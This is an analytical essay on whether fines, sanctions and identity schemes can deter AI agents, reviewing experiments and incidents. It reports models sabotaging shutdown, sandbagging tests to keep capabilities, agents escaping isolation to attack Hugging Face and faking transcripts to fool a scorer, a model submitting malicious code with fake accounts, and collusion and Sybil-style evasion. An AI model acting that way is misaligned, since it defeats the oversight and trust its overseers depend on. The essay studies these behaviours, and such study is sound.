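Many users have tried to get better work out of models by offering tips or making threats. For *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested whether this works on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models answered difficult science and engineering questions 25 times with each version of the prompt. Some prompts offered a thousand or a trillion dollars, while others threatened to shut the model down, punch it or kick a puppy.

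On average, the threats and offers made almost no difference to accuracy. They changed the results on individual questions, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points in either direction, but nobody could have predicted which questions would improve. One long threat written as an email made the Gemini models do worse, because they sometimes discussed the email and ignored the question.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also asked models how motivated they were. Its figures for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, show a clear gap between the model's reported motivation and its performance.

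| Prompt | Motivation reported before the task | Performance score |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 81.0 | 5.11 |
| Offer of money | 85.0 | 5.01 |
| Threat of losing money | 89.2 | 5.06 |

The offer of money and the threat both raised Mistral's reported motivation, but neither improved its work. The offer made the work slightly worse, and the threat led Mistral to write about 4% more text.

These tests measured how well a model answers a question, which is a poor guide to whether it will obey a rule. A model that already answers as well as it can won't do much better when offered a bribe, but it could still obey a rule to avoid a fine. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash responded strongly to a fine that existed only in its instructions.

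*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. Its six tasks included two kinds of incentive. Some changed the rewards of the task itself, as in a bargaining game whose rules subtracted an expected penalty from the agent's payoff. Others restated in words an objective the agent already had, such as telling an assistant that its performance depended on how much time its user spent on important work. The verbal incentives in four tasks had almost no effect on behaviour.

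The paper concludes that an incentive has to be part of the reward or the structure of the task. That may be too strong, since the fine in the purchasing experiment was only a written sentence. However, the fine had a stated amount that the assistant could compare with the saving, and the assistant already had instructions to watch costs. A written threat seems more likely to work when the penalty would hinder a goal the agent already has than when it depends on the agent adopting a new one.

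### Resisting shutdown and retraining

A model can show that it cares about staying on by disobeying an instruction in order to avoid being shut down. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of simple math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. They could edit the program that carried out the shutdown.

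In Palisade's initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown 79 times out of 100. When Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, since the models resisted less when other copies would survive.

The models may have resisted shutdown only because they had orders to finish the problems, and a computer that is off can't finish anything. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment but told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade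 later reported that some models, in some versions of its test, still sabotaged the shutdown despite instructions not to interfere, in one case up to 97% of the time.

If a model cares about running for its own sake, the threat of deletion works at any time, but if it cares only about finishing its work, the threat stops working once the work is done. The DeepMind result favours the second explanation for the models it covered, though the extra effect of the "only copy" warning is harder to explain that way.

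Models may also avoid losing capabilities. According to Apollo Research, GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose in tests where a good result would have led its developers to remove a capability, because keeping the capability would help it pursue a long-term goal. On the functional definition, it therefore cared more about the capability than about its test score.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from Apollo Research's routine tests of a Chinese model. The tests did not mention training or future models, but GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might use its outputs for training, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It also sometimes asked itself what kind of agent it wanted to be.

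An agent that cares how later models behave could have something to lose even if its task ends in an hour. It might behave better now to influence those models. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions models that describe their successors as future versions of themselves. The threat of retraining might therefore deter such an agent even if no fine could.

It might also teach the agent to pretend. GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals for later. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of metagaming and the pursuit of reward during training. If so, the model's concern for its successors may have developed from trying to score well.

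### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The largest body of evidence about what drives agents comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag by using one particular weakness in a program, and was told it would fail if it used any other method. The required method couldn't work for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs.

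OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

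The investigators used an AI system to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
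| Orders from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of the agents mainly wanted information about the scoring, and roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. No category concerned money or staying alive. Many of the agents wanted infrastructure, as the resource constraint thesis would predict, but they wanted it for the sake of a test result. Like the test-taker in the earlier example, they would have cared little about a fine.

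The agents responded strongly to a penalty that they believed would affect their scores. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, which led them to think that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag in a forbidden way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents tried to deceive the scorer by building altered versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and learning to fake records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small fakes.

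The threat of losing points affected something the agents cared about. Hundreds of them changed their plans because of it, mostly to conceal what they were doing.

Agents that thought they had already lost their points behaved differently from the rest. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag in a forbidden way and so, they believed, could never pass. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that could wreck the volunteer's own task. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and if a candidate was poisoned, they could use that to pressure it. One poisoned agent was told that it had no score left to lose and that its sacrifice would save hundreds. Another poisoned agent still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run would throw away its chance. It then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

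By contrast, an agent known as 49903 still expected to pass. It had prepared a device that might have bypassed the scoring, but it estimated a more than 10% chance that the device would ruin its result. It thought the device would help only if the flag it already had was wrong, which it considered less than 5% likely. It deleted the device minutes before submitting its work.

Deterrence depends on that comparison, and 49903 made it without any special design. The poisoned agents made a similar comparison but reached the opposite answer because they had nothing to lose. The economist George Stigler described the same problem for human criminals in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), where he pointed out that if the penalty for a small theft is already the maximum, a thief may as well commit a large one. Similarly, disqualifying an agent completely for its first offence removes the only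 thing that might restrain it afterwards.

Some agents took risks for others even when their own results were still at stake. An agent that values its peers' success can accept a loss on their behalf, so threatening only that agent may not deter it. Most agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway.

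The motives in the table are less certain than they look from the numbers. METR had no time to check the labels in detail, and around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. A commenter in the online discussion *Should OpenAI's rogue agent be punished?* asked whether models can truthfully report their past intentions at all. The transcripts avoid part of that problem because the agents wrote their reasoning as they acted. The agents believed the scorer would read their actions, but they showed no interest in disguising their thoughts.

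## How AI agents respond to sanctions in experiments

The agents that attacked Hugging Face changed their plans because of a penalty that OpenAI had never set up. In an experiment, researchers can impose a real penalty and measure how agents respond. So far, there is more evidence that sanctions on AI agents deter others than that they deter the offender.

### Agents trained on penalties

Reinforcement learning trains agents to increase their reward, and a sanction is a negative reward. A penalty that is large and frequent enough therefore changes their behaviour, as it did for the Q-learning platforms that stopped colluding. In other experiments, researchers tested whether agents could learn to impose such penalties on each other.

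In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had agents forage for berries and punish one another for eating forbidden kinds. Some berries were poisonous, but the harm came later, so agents had trouble learning what caused it. Immediate punishment from other agents made it easier to learn to avoid those berries. When the researchers also forbade a harmless berry, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of training. This is probably because the extra taboo gave them more practice at punishing violations.

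Agents can also learn from sanctions that fall on others. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), each agent has a component that predicts what its group will disapprove of. The agent receives a reward for disapproving when the component predicts that the group would, and a penalty for disapproving at other times.

In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019), agents that obeyed the rules jointly boycotted agents that broke them, much as Greif thought the Maghribi merchants did. In two simulated settings, this made obeying the best choice for each agent as long as the others obeyed.

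In all these experiments, penalties shape an agent during training, over very many repetitions. An agent built on a language model may face a particular fine only once and has to respond without retraining.

### A town with one persistent offender

*Guardrails Between Agents* describes the most detailed test of sanctions on language models. David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin built a simulated town of ten agents with different profiles, all running on the same Grok model. Each agent took one turn per game hour. It could talk, work, vote, recharge its energy, punch, intimidate, steal or set fire to buildings. In the two studies that tested sanctions, a punch or an act of intimidation earned the agent 80 points of Influence, which affected its earnings from work.

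In Study 2, a victim or witness could report a crime at the police station. In one version of the town, which imitated ordinary policing, a report led to a sanction with a probability taken from New South Wales police statistics (49% for intimidation). In the other version, the software kept a signed record of every action, so every true report led to a sanction. The researchers calculated that an offender lost 210 points from a proven report of intimidation, compared with the 80 it had gained. The sanction did not stop the offender from committing more crimes.

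Study 3 let agents report crimes from anywhere, because few victims had gone to the police station. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes in both studies, so it helps to count its crimes separately. Each row of the table gives the total for five runs, which lasted three game days in Study 2 and two in Study 3.

| Study and enforcement | All crimes | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine |
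|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, none | 191 | 152 | 39 |
| Study 2, ordinary proof | 267 | 249 | 18 |
| Study 2, certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 |
| Study 2, crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, ordinary proof | 154 | 126 | 28 |
| Study 3, certain proof | 118 | 107 | 11 |

In Study 2, crime was higher with sanctions than without them. But agents reported only about one crime in ten, and just 28 reports led to a sanction, so Anchor faced little risk of being sanctioned.

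Study 3 was a fairer test, because agents reported about a third of crimes. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. After 49 of the sanctions, the agent offended again before the run ended. Seven of the other eight sanctions came so late that the agent had little time to commit another crime.

Becker's model would have predicted this apparently complete failure of deterrence. Anchor committed 233 crimes in Study 3 and received a sanction for 23% of them. If they had all been acts of intimidation, the average penalty would have been about 49 points per crime, less than the gain of 80. For intimidation to bring a net loss, victims and witnesses would have had to report more than 38% of cases even with certain proof, and more than 78% with ordinary proof. An agent that cared only about Influence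 would therefore also have continued.

Influence probably mattered little to Anchor, however. When the researchers removed the effects of Influence in some extra runs of Study 2, crime fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", which it could do without points, so a larger fine might have failed as well.

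Offenders also retaliated against agents that had reported them, committing 61 such crimes in Study 2 and 32 in Study 3. People in the public goods game took similar revenge, though they had to guess who had fined them.

### The other nine agents

The other agents in the town behaved differently from Anchor. In Study 2 they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with ordinary proof and 9 with certain proof. Few of them received a sanction (three in all of Study 3), so if enforcement restrained them, it did so mainly through the threat of sanctions.

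It is not certain that enforcement caused the differences in crime. The instructions told agents that a reported crime "may be proven" in one version and "is always proven" in the other, so the researchers could not separate the effect of better proof from the effect of reading about it. The numbers are also small and vary widely. With certain proof in Study 2, total crime ranged from 2 in one run to 123 in another. The nine agents committed about 2.6 crimes per game day without enforcement in Study 2 and 2.8 with ordinary proof in Study 3, which is no improvement, though the studies are only roughly comparable.

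Blocking prevented crime much better than sanctions did. In eight runs across Studies 1 and 2, the software refused every attempt to use a crime tool, so there were no crimes. The agents still made 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. Some versions of the town in Study 1 allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one run agents that had used up their quota of intimidation started punching each other. Blocking also did nothing about other dangers, and one town without crime still collapsed because most of its agents ran out of energy.

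The town experiment is weak evidence about AI agents in general. All the agents used one model, which did not reason before acting, and the researchers ran each version only three to five times. They also had an interest in the result because they had designed the software that kept the records and blocked the crimes, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run. The experiment shows that a modest fine can fail against an agent whose instructions reward conflict, but it provides little evidence about an agent that breaks rules to save money.

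### Models that can fine each other

The software imposed the sanctions in the town, but in public goods games the players impose them on each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of such a game. At the start of each round, every player chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or fine each other after contributing to a common project, and a group without rewards or fines. Each token spent on a fine took three from the target, as in the version played by humans.

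If all seven players joined the group with fines and six contributed their 20 tokens, the seventh would gain about 15 tokens by contributing nothing. If the other six each spent one token on fining that player, the player would lose 18, so one token each was enough to deter a free rider as long as everybody took part.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with fines | Fines for every reward |
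|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Like all the models, Llama used rewards more than fines. It contributed as much as people did while almost never fining anyone, so its cooperation can't have been a reaction to fines it had received, although the possibility of a fine may have helped. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini usually chose the group without fines, and 69% of the time it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less. In one round it wrote that this group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation", so it would do best by contributing nothing.

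That is close to what the deterrence argument assumes about a calculating agent. But an agent that understands sanctions may also go where there are none, which is a weakness in the argument. Since the players chose their own group, the experiment can't show how o1-mini would have behaved if it couldn't leave. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

Fines among small models seem to achieve even less. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used models from the Qwen 2.5 family to repeat the game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities. Fines did not raise contributions, and the models often fined the wrong players. Without fines, the models' contributions stayed level or rose over the rounds, whereas people's usually fall. The models also kept contributing in the final round, even when the instructions made clear that it was the last. Teo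 concludes that they pick a way of playing at the start and don't revise it as they learn about the others. If so, a fine in one round would do little to change how they play in the next.

*Guardrails Between Agents* mentions a more encouraging result. In an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, costly punishment helped agents built on one model to keep cooperating over many generations.

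### Fines and exclusion in simulated markets

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared fines with other ways of keeping traders honest. Their market had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents instructed to care only about their own gain. Each agent could make one of three goods but needed the other two, so it had to trade. A trader could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. After 50 rounds the researchers began adding cheats, simple programs that never delivered, and by round 151 there were 16 of them.

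The table gives the honest agents' average gains under six of the eight arrangements.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator completes trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines, then suspension | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 852 |
| Agents can fine each other | 189 | 685 |

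Ng and Shen conclude that preventing bad trades works better than punishing them. If both sides used the mediator, neither could cheat. *CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde and colleagues, compared four arrangements in simpler games and also found that mediators and binding contracts sustained much more cooperation than reputation did. In its reputation test, new partners could see how a player had behaved before, so the result is some evidence that the fear of losing standing has a limited effect on language models.

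The market is a poor test of deterrence, though. The researchers had programmed the cheats always to cheat, so no penalty could have deterred them. Cutting ties with the cheats and suspending them probably helped through incapacitation, that is, by keeping them away from honest traders.

It is also unclear why the market where agents could fine each other did so badly. Ng and Shen say each agent left the punishing to others, but if nobody had fined anyone, this market should have earned about as much as the one with messages only. It earned far less, 189 against 318, even before the cheats arrived. The agents may have wasted their gains on fines, or the option to fine may have distracted them from trading. Each arrangement was run only once, so the difference could also be chance.

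A simulated market with an automatic regulator provides better evidence for deterrence. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two companies, each run by a language model, decided how much of two goods to produce. The companies could not talk to each other, but they could raise their profits if each dominated one good and left the other to its rival. The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three regimes. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which included some capable of reasoning.

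The first regime had no rules against collusion, and half of the runs ended in severe collusion. In the second, each company's instructions banned collusion, but this made no reliable difference. The third regime added a regulator program that watched the public market data. It issued a warning at the first signs of collusion, then a fine, and finally a suspension. A company could return to good standing by competing again. Before each round, the companies received a notice of their status, the penalties they faced and how to recover. With the regulator, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

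The researchers based the regulator's design on a condition much like Becker's, in which the expected loss from fines and suspension is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding.

The failure of the written ban suggests that the models responded to the prospect of a penalty rather than to the rule. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines themselves, because the companies also received a notice every round, and being told that a regulator is reviewing its conduct might be enough to change a model's behaviour. A more basic problem is that the regulator and the researchers both measured collusion by how the companies divided up the goods. Companies that colluded in a different way would have escaped the fine, and the researchers would have counted this as a success. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were also testing their own system, as the town's designers were.

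Still, this experiment is about as close as any comes to the situation described in the deterrence argument. The agents pursued profit, the fines took profit away, and the same agents stayed in the market long enough for a fine to matter. Anchor also stayed long enough for the sanctions against it to matter, but they took away nothing it needed for its aim of causing conflict.

### Hearing that someone else was fined

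Telling agents that another company was punished has produced some of the largest effects. In one version of their experiment with the purchasing assistants described earlier, Okamoto and colleagues mentioned the environmental regulation without ordering the assistants to follow it, and said that the fine was small and an audit unlikely. Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier only 8% of the time under these instructions, but 92% of the time when they added that another company had been fined. Gemini 3 Flash went from 12% to 80%, while GLM 4.7 Flash, the least obedient model, hardly changed.

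News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was clear in only two models. It was 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok.

News of a fine could make the assistant expect to be fined too, or it could show that people take the rule seriously. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) makes the same distinction between a sanction as a reason to obey a norm and as evidence that the norm exists. Its simulated agents learned norms without any sanctions, by watching how others behaved.

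In another test, Okamoto and colleagues added a board-approved company policy that put cost first. Five models, including Grok and Gemini, then chose a certified supplier at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine, including the largest and likeliest one, which should have made a certified supplier cheaper on average. This suggests that the models were not simply comparing costs, and they seem to have treated the policy as permission to ignore the regulation.

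Urgency had a similar effect. When the fine was small and unlikely and the user said the order was urgent, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time. The certified suppliers were slower, which gave the assistants some reason to avoid them, but a company that relies on fines to keep its assistants honest can expect many urgent orders.

*Law in Silico* found a more regular pattern in its simulated citizens. They committed more crimes when told that people rarely got into trouble for them than when told nothing about punishment. When told that serious consequences were likely, they committed none in any of the three situations tested. None of them had already been punished in these situations, so the results only cover the threat of punishment. The online simulation by Arbel and colleagues provides individual examples rather than a measured effect.

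These experiments and the one with the town suggest that describing punishment in a model's instructions can have a strong effect. It is much less clear whether a penalty changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it. These effects are easy to confuse in agents built on language models, because a past fine and a threat both reach the agent as a few words in its instructions or notes.

### A refusal from a real software project

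AI agents have begun to encounter people outside the laboratory who can refuse them. In a July 2026 test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, the episode was discovered because the maintainer refused.

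Refusing a contribution is a block rather than a sanction, and some of the usual safeguards had been deliberately relaxed for the test. But the fake accounts matter for any sanction that works by exclusion, because an agent that can invent supporters can also invent a new identity after a ban, more easily than the banned artist who could open five new accounts.

Anthropic later replayed the episode with newer Claude models, which began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for the original model. *Guardrails Between Agents* attributes the improvement to training.

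## Which agent a sanction should fall on

The third condition for deterrence, that the penalty falls on the agent that broke the rule, can fail for AI agents even if investigators know exactly what happened. A court may be wrong about who committed a crime, but it can be sure that each human body is one person. AI agents don't divide up this way, because an agent can copy itself, split a job among helpers built on other companies' models, combine their notes into one memory and end them all a minute later.

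Arbel and colleagues compare the difficulty of identifying which agent to sanction to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one by one. An agent may start out on one model and later receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original is left. If it owes a fine from its first month, it is unclear whether the system now running should pay. If an agent is copied and each copy keeps a different half of its memories, either could claim that the other owes the fine. Observing the copies may not help, since two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

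### Four possible targets

In the full version of the earlier story about the householder whose AI agent sped up his home internet by using a defence contractor's network, some of the agent's helpers consulted MeshBoost, a mapping service run by other AI agents. One or more of the programs involved entered default passwords on nearby routers. The log shows that an instance calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it.

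A court that wanted to punish somebody other than the service could aim at four things.

| Target | Sanction | Who loses by it |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Delete the copy that approved the route | That copy, if it still exists |
| The model | Withdraw or retrain Claude 6.1 | The developer, and everyone who uses the model |
| The account | Suspend it and take the balance | The householder, and whichever agents use the account next |
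| The operator | Fine the householder | The householder |

Deleting the instance is the most precise of these sanctions but probably the least useful, because three months have passed and some instances, such as the small Qwen helpers, stopped running long ago.

Punishing the model makes sense if all its instances share the same goals, or if the fault came from its training. Otherwise it punishes every instance for what one of them did. Punishing the model also leaves out the helpers that ran on other models.

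Suspending the account would stop whatever was using it, but the agents that use it next may have had nothing to do with the break-in. It would also leave MeshBoost's account open. The householder tapped "Yes" and declined to look at the technical details. A fine might persuade him to read them next time, but he probably would not have spotted the problem even if he had read them.

An accurate log may also lead a court to punish the wrong agent. Arbel and colleagues suggest a variation in which a criminal gets round the safeguards of one GPT-7 instance and tells it to build a network of hijacked computers. The instance launches fifteen Qwen copies, which lure an innocent Claude instance into making the connection. The log would then correctly name the Claude instance as the agent that made the connection.

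### Cheap new names

Even if a community correctly identifies an agent, the agent can escape the loss of its reputation by taking a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when people had begun to trade online under invented names.

Take the trader from the earlier example, who earns 10 in each period from honest dealing and values each period at 90% of the one before. Permanent exclusion costs him 90. But if he can buy a fresh identity for c and carry on trading, he never loses more than c:

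loss = the smaller of dv/(1 − d) and c

If a new name costs c = 5, a fraud worth 60 leaves the fraudster 55 better off. He can repeat it under each new name, however thoroughly the community spreads the news about the old one.

A community can defend itself by distrusting newcomers. If nobody deals with a new name for its first k periods, a trader who drops his old name also gives up k periods of earnings. His total loss is then c + 90 × (1 − 0.9^k), as long as this is less than 90.

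| Cost of a new name | Periods without trade | Loss from being caught | Deters a fraud worth 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new name available | – | 90 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 41.9 | No |
| 0 | 11 | 61.8 | Yes |
| 65 | 0 | 65 | Yes |

Honest newcomers also have to go through the waiting period. When names are free and the wait lasts 11 periods, a newcomer who never cheats loses 61.8 of the 90 that his future trade is worth. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no arrangement produces much more cooperation than one that puts newcomers at this kind of disadvantage. An entry fee would let the community trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out honest people who expect to earn little. The community could instead give each person a single free name that they can never replace.

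These remedies work less well for AI agents. An agent can keep trading under its old name while a copy waits under a new one, which a human trader can't easily do. Suppose keeping a spare copy idle costs 0.5 a period. Preparing a new name through the 11-period wait then costs about 5.5, so an agent with such a name in reserve loses roughly that much when it abandons its old one, instead of 61.8. A marketplace could require newcomers to do something more expensive than wait, but honest newcomers would have to do it too.

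Giving every agent one permanent name seems better, but someone would first have to decide what counts as one agent. A passport office can issue one passport per body, but a registrar would need some other rule for the household agent and its seventeen copies.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties an act to a human who may have to answer for it, such as the user, owner or developer. Banks do something similar when they check their customers' identities. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty can set those goals back.

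Thin identity needs only a reliable record that links each act to a person. The record leads to the same householder whether the seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen. But people who might be liable have a reason to keep their agents anonymous, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

Sometimes no responsible person can be found. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. Other systems might be assembled from open-source code by so many contributors that none is clearly responsible.

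Arbel and colleagues think thin identity would not be enough even if it worked perfectly. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee going on a murderous rampage when the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way of knowing what he planned, while he knew and could have chosen not to kill anyone. Likewise, an operator who checked every decision an AI agent made would lose most of the benefit of using one.

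Comparing an AI agent to an employee assumes that the agent is also a single, lasting unit. An employee is a good target for punishment because he is obviously one person and will still be that person at the trial. Before the law can treat an AI agent the same way, someone has to identify the unit that corresponds to the employee. Nobody can reliably read goals from a model's weights, so Arbel and colleagues propose creating conditions under which AI agents would sort themselves into such units.

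### The algorithmic corporation

Their proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It would work as follows.

1. The owners register the company and disclose who they are. A sale of the company takes effect only when it appears in the public record.
2. An AI manager receives a private key, a secret code with which it can sign documents. The registry publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.
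3. The company holds money, computing power and other property in its own name. It can make contracts, sue and be sued.
4. The manager gives other AI systems tokens that carry limited powers. One copy might be able to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.
5. A bank or supplier checks each signature against the registry, which takes a fraction of a second. If an agent tries to go beyond its powers, the transaction fails, like a card payment over the limit.
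6. After an incident, investigators follow the signatures back from the token to the key, the company and its owners.

Everything signed with the company's credentials counts as the company's own act. The company can't plead that a helper copy exceeded its instructions, since the copy isn't a legal person. The victim doesn't need to know which copy was at fault. The manager is better placed to find out and has a reason to cancel that copy's token.

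An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, as with other corporations. Courts could make them pay more if they ordered the wrongdoing, mixed the company's money with their own or gave the company too little capital. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and would be willing to drop it if it worked badly.

The signatures don't cover everything an agent does. A supplier can refuse an unsigned order, but a router that still has its default password lets in anyone who types it. The agent that broke into the contractor's network would not have needed to sign anything, so investigators would have to work from its purchases, such as computing time or MeshBoost's advice. Arbel and colleagues accept that market pressure alone can't protect strangers who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated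 car. They think the law should eventually require AI agents that act in public to be registered, and should penalise businesses that deal with unregistered ones.

### Would A-corps become coherent agents?

Registration and keys provide thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to come from the manager's interest in the company's property, because an AI system needs resources to achieve its goals and could hold them only through an A-corp.

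Suppose one Claude instance is told to book its user a flight to Istanbul and holds the company's key. Another instance, told to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for a share of control. If the Istanbul instance hands over full powers, the Copenhagen instance may spend the money on its own ticket, and the Istanbul instance will have no legal remedy. So the Istanbul instance first lets the other look up the price of a car to the airport, and extends its powers only if that goes well. The Copenhagen instance accepts because it can do nothing without access to the company's money. Arbel and colleagues expect managers in this position to reserve full control for AI systems that share their goals, which would make the company behave like a single agent.

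Managers will misjudge some of their helpers, and Arbel and colleagues rely on selection among companies to deal with this. If two AI systems with conflicting goals both control a company, each has a reason to spend the money before the other does, and the company soon can't pay for the computing power they run on. The companies that survive will tend to be those whose managers' goals don't conflict.

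This is a reasonable account of why a quarrelling company might fail, but it doesn't fully support the claim that survivors will respond to legal penalties. Selection removes companies that lose money. If breaking a rule is profitable even after the expected fine, selection favours the companies that break it, and more coherent companies will be better at breaking it. Selection favours companies that obey the rule only when fines are large enough and likely enough to make breaking it unprofitable.

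Selection also takes time. An A-corp with badly matched managers may cause a lot of damage before it runs out of money, or may never run out if its business is profitable enough to cover the waste. If most A-corps use the same two or three models, they may all make the same mistake, leaving no better-run competitors to take their place.

The incentive may be weak from the start, because the property ultimately belongs to people. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner won't naturally want an AI manager to spend the company's assets on its own goals, and might take the money out as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful company could let the manager use some of the company's assets as a sort of salary. Without such an arrangement, the manager loses something from a fine only if its goals depend on the company's success.

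The attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence on whether AI agents guard access as carefully as the argument requires, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. Arbel and colleagues would expect copies with shared goals to cooperate. Nobody has yet tested the theory on competing companies with real assets.

### Companies that copy themselves

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make the harshest criticism of AI-run companies, arguing that giving AI systems almost any rights would gradually take control away from people. They call a company without human managers a machine corporation. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

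The main scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) involves thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves the company's assets to its sister companies, and sets up new companies to hold them. Security researchers call this pattern a Sybil attack, in which one person operates many fake identities, although here each identity is a real company with the right to sue.

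Arbel and colleagues anticipated part of this in another footnote. They argue that an AI manager won't set up a company for every instance, because each company has to be registered and given capital, and because a business divided so finely is hard to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

Splitting a business into as few as ten companies can limit what victims collect. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite elsewhere in their article, a taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs tried to hold the owner personally liable, and the court rejected the claim as he first presented it. Human managers already find this kind of split worthwhile, and the paperwork would be cheaper for AI managers.

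The cost of capital is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because a company can move its capital to another company. Suppose an A-corp has $100,000 and could gain $40,000 by breaking a rule, with a 50% chance of a $100,000 fine. The expected loss is $50,000, so the company obeys. Now suppose that, once an investigation begins, it can move $80,000 to a sister company at a cost of $2,000. The fine can then take only the remaining $20,000 or so, which lowers the expected loss to about $11,000 and makes breaking the rule profitable. Courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to avoid paying, but in this example they would have to recover the $80,000 almost three times out of four to restore deterrence.

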